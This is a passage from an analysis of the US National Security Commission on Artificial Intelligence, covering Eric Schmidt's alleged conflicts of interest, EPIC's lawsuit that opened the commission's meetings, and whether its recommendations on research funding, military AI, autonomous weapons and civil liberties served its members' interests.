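Her letter, sent 14 months after the commission had closed, asked ten questions and requested answers by January 17, 2023. She wanted to know whether Schmidt or any other commissioner had received waivers, whether the Pentagon had asked anyone to sell investments, and whether it had advised Schmidt to recuse himself over Beacon.

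No reply to the letter is known. In July 2023, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) listed the letter among her work on Pentagon ethics but didn't mention a reply. Her September 2023 letter on the two special government employees discussed Schmidt again but didn't mention one either.

That second letter quoted a remark Schmidt made at a Capitol Hill event in June 2023. He said that people who work on a commission and then join the government "are your emissaries", and compared this to a rule of business that a company is likely to buy from you if you can place your own person inside it. Warren took this as a description of influence-peddling. Schmidt may only have meant that former staff help to get a commission's recommendations adopted, which every commission hopes for, but the comparison was unfortunate given his investments in defense contractors.

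Warren's proposed Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act would close some of these gaps. It would make agencies publish ethics and recusal information for members of advisory committees, and would hold special government employees to the same ethics laws as other federal employees. If it had been in force in 2019, anyone could have looked up many of the facts at issue in the argument about Schmidt.

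### A Chinese fund and a private trip

In April 2024 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group that investigates technology companies, published *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. Tax filings cited in the report show that in 2019 a foundation that Schmidt and his wife control put nearly $17 million into a fund that passes its money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI investments. Hillhouse's holdings included Alibaba and Baidu, and it had led a funding round for Yitu, whose facial recognition software Chinese police use. The same foundation now houses Schmidt's think tank, SCSP.

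The money belonged to a foundation, but Section 208 might still have applied, because it also covers the interests of any organization that an official serves as a director or trustee. A stake in Chinese AI would have given Schmidt a reason to play down the threat from China, yet the commission he chaired emphasized that threat. The finding therefore makes him look inconsistent more than it suggests that the money influenced the commission's advice.

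The commission's final report also calls Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth". Accounts differ on whether the passage treats the firm as a rival or as a model to copy, and the phrase alone would fit either reading. The Tech Transparency Project reads it as an example of the competition the West faces. The context supports this reading, because the passage is part of a recommendation on how to promote technology that fits democratic values.

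The second finding is more troubling for Schmidt because it involves government staff. In September 2019 an employee of Schmidt Futures emailed one of the commission's research directors about Schmidt's trip to China that November. The employee asked about possible meetings on AI "in a personal capacity" and copied in Bajraktari, the commission's executive director. The research director replied the same day, "happy to help out". The Schmidt Futures employee then assigned tasks, including a one-page paper on interesting companies in Beijing.

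Schmidt flew to China on November 19, two weeks after the commission's interim report warned of strategic competition with China. He dined with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who invests in Chinese AI companies, and met Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. According to a Chinese summary of their meeting, he told Fu that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy.

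Special government employees may not ask subordinates to spend official time on private business. This rule applies whether or not a "particular matter" is involved, so the trip comes closer to a breach than any of Schmidt's reported investments. Schmidt's own employee called the engagements personal, though meeting Chinese AI investors could arguably teach the chair of an AI commission something useful. The emails don't show what the commission's staff recommended, and they may have done little work or none. The names of the people who received the tasks are blacked out. SCSP declined to comment, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

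### How EPIC opened the commission

For its first sixteen months the commission met in private. It held plenary meetings on March 11, May 20, July 11 and October 24, 2019, and on January 15, 2020, without announcing any of them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It also received more than 100 briefings in its first year.

EPIC asked the Pentagon for the commission's records in February 2019 and asked the commission itself on September 11. The commission acknowledged the request but did nothing more, and EPIC sued on September 27. EPIC relied mainly on two laws. FOIA requires agencies to release existing records when someone asks for them. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires advisory committees to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers without waiting for a request.

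In the first ruling, on October 16, Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order the immediate release of records because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

The government then argued that FOIA did not apply at all, since the commission was not an "agency". On December 3, 2019, McFadden rejected this because Congress had set up the commission as an establishment in the executive branch, a kind of body that FOIA covers. The same defense act had exempted another body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from FOIA, so Congress knew how to exempt the AI commission if it had wanted to.

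After losing, the government used the ruling to argue that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, so FACA could not apply. McFadden responded in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a June 1 ruling of the US District Court for the District of Columbia. He compared the commission to Janus, the two-faced Roman god, with one face looking back at old records and the other forward to future meetings.

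McFadden's argument depends on federal law having more than one definition of "agency". Under the older definition, an agency must have substantial authority of its own, such as the power to make binding decisions. In 1974 Congress widened the definition for FOIA only. The commission could only make recommendations and had no power to compel testimony, so it did not meet the older definition, though it did meet the wider one. The precedents holding that a body could not be both an agency and an advisory committee all concerned the older definition. McFadden therefore concluded that a purely advisory body could be subject to both FOIA and the advisory committee law. EPIC lost a few of its claims by the same reasoning, because they relied on a third law that uses the older definition.

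The government also argued that FACA exempts committees made up wholly of "full-time, or permanent part-time" federal employees, and that the commissioners were federal employees under Section 1051. McFadden held that they were neither permanent nor part-time.

He reasoned that they were temporary because Congress had appointed them for the life of a body that it called temporary and had given a fixed closing date. The government offered several definitions of "permanent", but one was circular and the others did not fit people whose jobs had an end date.

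McFadden also found that the members were intermittent, which under federal employment rules means their work was too "sporadic and unpredictable" to schedule regularly. He noted that they all had day jobs and that the full commission met only every other month. This finding is less convincing than the finding that they were temporary, since a meeting every other month sounds fairly regular. But the government barely contested it, and the members' temporary status was enough to decide the matter.

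McFadden also considered that, if the government won, officials could avoid FACA by putting private citizens on a short-lived committee and calling them federal employees. The arrangement that let commissioners keep their company jobs thus helped give the public a right to observe their work.

### What became public

McFadden ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. The commission held its first public meeting seven weeks later, about seven months before its final report. It had already met in private for more than a year, during which it chose its subjects and sent Congress its first recommendations.

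The commission released records of the closed period through the FOIA half of the case, in fourteen batches between January 2020 and February 2021, and EPIC posted them online. The first batch had 105 pages. Working group papers followed in April 2020, and emails to and from Catz, Horvitz and Jassy in November. Andrew Moore's and Schmidt's emails came out from December onward. The last batch is dated February 26, 2021, three days before the commissioners approved the final report, which left very little time for anyone to use the emails to question the recommendations.

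Among the records, EPIC drew attention to a document on Chinese surveillance that calls mass surveillance a "killer application" for AI, and to an outside presentation that endorsed AI tools for screening job applicants. These documents show what the commission was reading, but not whether it agreed with them.

Even after the rulings against it, the commission could withhold drafts and internal advice, because FACA's duty to publish records is subject to FOIA's exemptions. The papers it withheld included Schmidt's disclosure form.

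## How far the membership explains the recommendations

There are three plausible explanations for the commission's advice. Congress may have settled most of it beforehand by asking, in Section 1051, how to advance AI and keep an advantage. The commissioners may have known things about AI that others in government didn't. Or they may have favored policies that would make money for themselves or their employers.

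The mandate, the members' expertise and their self-interest would each produce a report in favor of more research money and closer ties between the Pentagon and technology companies, so finding those things in the final report doesn't show which explanation is right. If the mandate explains the advice, almost any fifteen people would have reached similar conclusions, and they would have dealt properly with military risk and ethics, which Congress also listed. If expertise explains it, outside specialists with nothing to gain should mostly agree with the advice, and some of it should be unwelcome to the members' employers. If self-interest explains it, the commission should have picked the option its members' companies could sell whenever a goal could be reached in several ways, and it should have avoided rules binding those companies.

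The table applies this to five of the main recommendations. The names come mostly from 2019 working group records, so other commissioners may have contributed later.

| Recommendation | What Section 1051 had asked about | Commissioners known to have worked on the subject | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by 2026 | Research, with no amount | Moore, Schmidt, Horvitz | Universities, research agencies, companies that win grants |
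| Shared computing for researchers | Research and data sharing | Moore, Schmidt, Horvitz | University researchers, cloud companies |
| Faster military buying and adoption of AI | Defense needs and public-private partnerships | Catz, Jassy, McFarland, Chien, Clyburn | Cloud companies, defense contractors, start-ups and their investors |
| No ban on autonomous weapons | Military risk and the law of armed conflict | Work; the applications group | The armed forces, weapons makers |
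| Civil liberties safeguards | Ethics | Horvitz, Clyburn, Griffiths | People affected by the government's use of AI |

### Research money and shared computing

The commission asked Congress to double non-defense AI research spending every year, from a base of $1 billion, to reach $32 billion in fiscal year 2026. It also wanted a National Technology Foundation, with an eventual budget of about $20 billion a year, to turn research into usable technology. Both proposals are in NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the detailed plan for chapter 11 of the final report.

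The mandate explains the subject of the funding request but not its size, and the members' self-interest explains the size rather badly. The commission wanted to prioritize research that companies were unlikely to fund, such as testing methods and privacy protection. It also proposed fellowships to stop professors from leaving universities for industry, which meant asking the government to compete for staff with companies like Google and Microsoft. Those companies would still have gained from a larger supply of graduates, and some grants would have gone to industry. Winters objected less to the sum than to the lack of a mechanism to stop the government from subsidizing private AI vendors without good reason.

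Congress never came close to the target. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the government spent about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, a fifth of the $16 billion that the schedule required by then. CSIS still supports more public funding, based on the standard economic argument that companies underinvest in early research because much of the benefit goes to others.

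The shared computing proposal, called the National AI Research Resource, addressed the gap between most universities and a group made up of elite universities and large technology companies. It would give verified researchers and students computing power, data sets and technical help, and would initially cost $30 million a year.

Self-interest fits better as an explanation here, because the government could either build its own data center or rent capacity from companies. The commission recommended private technology, to avoid the "high startup costs of a government-run data center", and four of its members worked for companies that rent out such capacity. The cost argument may well be right, and people who run data centers are well placed to make it. But they also profit if the government accepts it, so their expertise can't be separated from their interest on this point.

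The initial sum was tiny beside the JEDI contract, so it is an unlikely motive on its own, but the proposed spending later grew. On the commission's earlier advice, Congress had already ordered a task force to plan the resource (NAIRR Task Force, 2023). The task force's plan would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023).

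Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who was then faculty director of New York University's AI Now Institute, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that the AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing that a few companies control, not from scientific breakthroughs. On that view, a public program that rents from those companies lets more people use AI but leaves the companies in control of it. The commission acknowledged the problem, warning that the concentration of the AI industry was stifling competition, according to VentureBeat. Executives of four large technology companies signed that warning, which suggests they were not only protecting their employers.

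### Buying AI for the military

The commission wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI widely by 2025. Schmidt, Work and colleagues told Congress in *Joint Written Testimony* (2021) that this would require faster purchasing and budget procedures and retiring some older weapons. The commission also wanted $8 billion a year for the Pentagon's own AI research by 2025, according to AIP. It recommended that the Pentagon run AI projects on an internal platform supplied by "a pool of vetted cloud companies" and automate its paperwork with commercial products, WIRED reported in *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021).

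This is close to what Congress had asked for, and nearly every commissioner with an industry tie had something to gain from it, though their interests differed. The commission proposed that the Pentagon quadruple its contracts with early-stage technology companies over five years, and that purchasing officials encourage programs of all sizes to seek a bid from at least one company outside the traditional defense industry. These changes would help start-ups and their investors, including Schmidt and Louie. They would do less for Amazon and would bring new competitors to Raytheon, which had ties to Work and McFarland.

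When the commissioners voted on the final report, Moore and Horvitz abstained from chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest, VentureBeat reported. Chapter 2 describes the Pentagon's new digital platform, and chapter 11 contains the research and computing proposals. This is the clearest known case of commissioners abstaining because of their employers. VentureBeat doesn't list Catz or Jassy as abstaining, though Oracle and Amazon sold the same kind of services, and Jassy urged Congress at the meeting to act quickly. The abstentions also came very late, since Moore and Horvitz had sat in the research working group in 2019.

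### The refusal to back a weapons ban

Congress told the commission to consider the risks of military AI but not what to conclude about them. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission concluded that the Pentagon's existing procedures could keep autonomous weapons lawful and that the United States should not support a global ban. It gave three main reasons:

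- Countries had been discussing such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition.
- Nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the weapons' software, which governments would be unlikely to allow.
- Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a treaty would mainly restrict the United States and its allies.

The argument about verification is in tension with another part of the chapter, where the commission wanted Russia and China to pledge that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, though it admitted that nobody could verify those pledges either. It thought the pledges could still help, because a country that trusts its rivals not to automate nuclear launches has less reason to automate its own. The two cases may differ, since an army might gain more from cheating on autonomous weapons. If so, the argument against a ban depends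 mostly on the prediction about Russia and China. The commission left open the possibility of limits on particular weapons if verification became possible, and it recommended research on how to verify them.

Work had made up his mind long before. In an August 2019 speech, he attacked the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations that wants a ban. He said the campaign was trying to ban a weapon that didn't exist, in terms so broad that they would also rule out targeting aids that save civilians (Breaking Defense, *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’*, 2019). In January 2021 he argued that autonomous weapons would probably make fewer mistakes than soldiers do, and said it was "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis" (Dastin and Dave, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, 2021). That is a good argument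 for testing the weapons, but a weaker one for letting armies use them before anyone knows whether the hypothesis is true.

Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, replied to Work in 2019 that a preemptive ban is meant for weapons that don't exist yet. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had spoken to one of the commission's groups that May, made an objection that was harder to answer. He agreed with Work that robot tanks and fighter jets were not the main danger, but he worried about cheap swarming drones that terrorists or brutal governments could use for mass killing. He told Breaking Defense that Work should propose treaty language that allowed the uses he favored and blocked those weapons. The commission's answer was research on technical ways to keep such weapons from spreading. A later piece in Just Security said the commission should have looked harder at the danger to civilians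 from weapons whose users don't choose a specific target.

Work's seat on Raytheon's board gave him a financial reason to oppose a ban, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits* later noted that he was listed as board chair of an AI contractor. But his view can be explained without the money, because the US government already opposed a ban and he had been promoting military AI in office before he joined Raytheon. The membership mattered here mainly because no commissioner is known to have argued for a ban. There was some caution among the industry members, though. A Microsoft member, who must have been Horvitz, warned in January 2021 that pressure to build fast-reacting machines could escalate conflicts, and the chapter contains a similar warning.

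### Safeguards without limits

The commission asked Congress to require AI risk and impact assessments from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) lists recommendations for an independent auditor for AI systems and a larger role for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. The commission also recommended better ways for people harmed by the government's use of AI to seek redress.

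Nobody on the commission stood to make money from the ethics recommendations, so financial self-interest can't explain them. The commission covered ethics because Congress had listed it in the mandate. Members' expertise probably explains how detailed the recommendations were, since Horvitz told WIRED that he had led the commission's work on "Trustworthy and Ethical AI".

But most of the new duties would fall on government agencies, and the commission proposed no outright legal limits on how they could use AI. It wrote in *Upholding Democratic Values* that it would not "endeavor to draw all of the lines", and it left legal limits to a new task force. EPIC had asked for binding limits during the drafting. Its counsel, John Davisson, told Nextgov that addressing this question was part of the commission's job, but that the commission had left it to "the next advisory body". Patrick Toomey of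 the American Civil Liberties Union also wanted protections in place before agencies deployed the systems widely.

Winters also complained to WIRED that the commission had failed to recommend comprehensive privacy legislation. The commissioners did mention a national data protection law in their testimony, but as a way to keep Americans' data from foreign adversaries. A general privacy law would have restricted Google, Amazon and Microsoft directly, so self-interested commissioners would be expected to leave it out. Congress had asked about national security and not consumer privacy, but the commission read its mandate broadly enough to recommend changes to patent law, immigration and school education, and that reading left room for privacy too. The omission is the best evidence for the critics in the final report, though a commission without a single privacy advocate might have left privacy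 out without any thought of profit.

### The argument over industry influence

In WIRED, Whittaker criticized the commission as a whole, calling it an "extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" whose proposals could bring large technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars. In her essay's abstract, she argues that the industry's dominance of AI research puts critical researchers in a precarious position and could deprive the public of knowledge about AI's costs. If she is right, the commission can't fully answer its critics by pointing to the hundreds of experts it consulted, because some of them may have depended on the same companies.

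WIRED asked the companies about conflicts of interest and got mostly evasive replies. Schmidt's spokesperson said that Pentagon lawyers had reviewed his ethics paperwork. Bajraktari gave a better defense: most of the commissioners came from outside the technology industry, and lawmakers and government agencies had appointed all of them. He was right about the majority if the industry is defined narrowly, which puts four or five commissioners in it. The nominators also knew who employed Jassy and Catz, and they chose practitioners on purpose. A commission without any would have known less about what computing costs or why start-ups avoid Pentagon contracts.

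The report also won strong praise, though much of it came from people close to the commission or the AI market. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, called it "probably the most important commission report since the 9/11 Commission" at an event of the Center for a New American Security, where Work had been a senior fellow. Others who praised it in Nextgov included executives at Booz Allen and Deloitte, which sell AI services. Davisson's opinion counts for more because EPIC had sued the commission and had no reason to flatter it. He called mandatory risk assessments one of the report's most important reforms and supported a stronger oversight board.

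Defenders can also point to the unanimous vote by commissioners chosen by both parties. The vote was nearly a formality because the members had already reached consensus in January and February, according to a Federal Register notice by NSCAI (2021). Even so, that consensus makes a slant toward one party or one cloud company unlikely.

The commissioners' agreement is much weaker evidence that their advice was sound. Agreement is reassuring when the people agreeing had reasons to object, but those likely to object to the advice on binding limits or a weapons ban had no seat on the commission. Commissions also work to produce unanimity. According to FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025), members of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which advised on cyber defense, weighed whether a divisive proposal was worth having to publish minority views. The AI commission postponed its dispute over "malign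 AI", apparently also to preserve unanimity.

### Before and after the meetings opened

If secrecy helped industry, the advice should have changed once the court opened the meetings in 2020, and at first it appears to have done so. The commission wrote its November 2019 interim report while its meetings were closed. A footnote in that report called the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, "a significant obstacle" to standardizing privacy rules, as quoted in EPIC's *Report Raises New Concerns About Privacy Safeguards for US AI Deployment* (2019). An email of October 18, 2019, released by NSCAI (2020), contains the draft paragraph behind the footnote, which describes how the law restricts companies from collecting and sharing personal data without consent. The 2021 final report, by contrast, has a chapter on civil liberties and the safeguards that Davisson praised.

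Comparing the interim report with the 2021 report gives only weak evidence for the effect of openness. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that the interim report offered seven guiding principles and deliberately made no final recommendations, so it would not have contained detailed safeguards in any case. It also warned that AI could increase human rights abuses, so the commission had considered the subject in private. By 2021 the staff had done another sixteen months of work, and ethics had its own line of effort.

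The timing doesn't fit well either. In October 2020, three months after the first public meeting, the commission voted on a large set of recommendations. In *US Commission Sidesteps American Values in Recommendations on AI*, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy found that the 263-page draft often mentioned privacy and fairness but had no specific proposals to put them into practice. These came only in the final report. Public criticism may have helped produce them, but the commission rejected EPIC's main request after hearing it in public.

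### Commissions with members of Congress

The AI commission had no sitting legislators, while the Solarium Commission had four, along with four executive branch officials and six people from outside government. The later National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology also had four members of Congress, and Schmidt served on it too.

Commissions can only recommend, so having a member who can introduce a bill should be a great advantage. A member of the Solarium commission's staff told FDD, the think tank that now houses the commission's successor, that having "sitting subcommittee chairmen" made the big difference. Nine months after the commission reported, the defense act for fiscal year 2021 included 22 Solarium provisions. The biotechnology commission reported in April 2025, its congressional members introduced a bill within days, and more than a dozen of its recommendations became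 law that December.

Yet the AI commission did about as well without legislators. It counted 19 of its recommendations in the same 2021 defense act, which became law before the commission had finished its final report. The counts aren't strictly comparable, since one provision can cover several recommendations or only part of one. But they give no reason to think the lack of lawmakers kept the commission's advice out of law.

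Part of the reason is that the AI commission and the Solarium Commission used similar methods. Both gave Congress draft legislation that it could add to the defense bill it passes every year. They also shared an ally in Representative James Langevin, a Solarium commissioner who chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee that held hearings on the AI commission's work. The AI commission could rely on his support even though he was not a member.

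Legislators on the commission might have helped more with funding. The Solarium Commission's congressional members lobbied the colleagues who control spending, while Congress left the AI commission's largest request, $32 billion for research, mostly unfunded. Even so, four legislators probably would not have persuaded Congress to multiply a research budget by 32.
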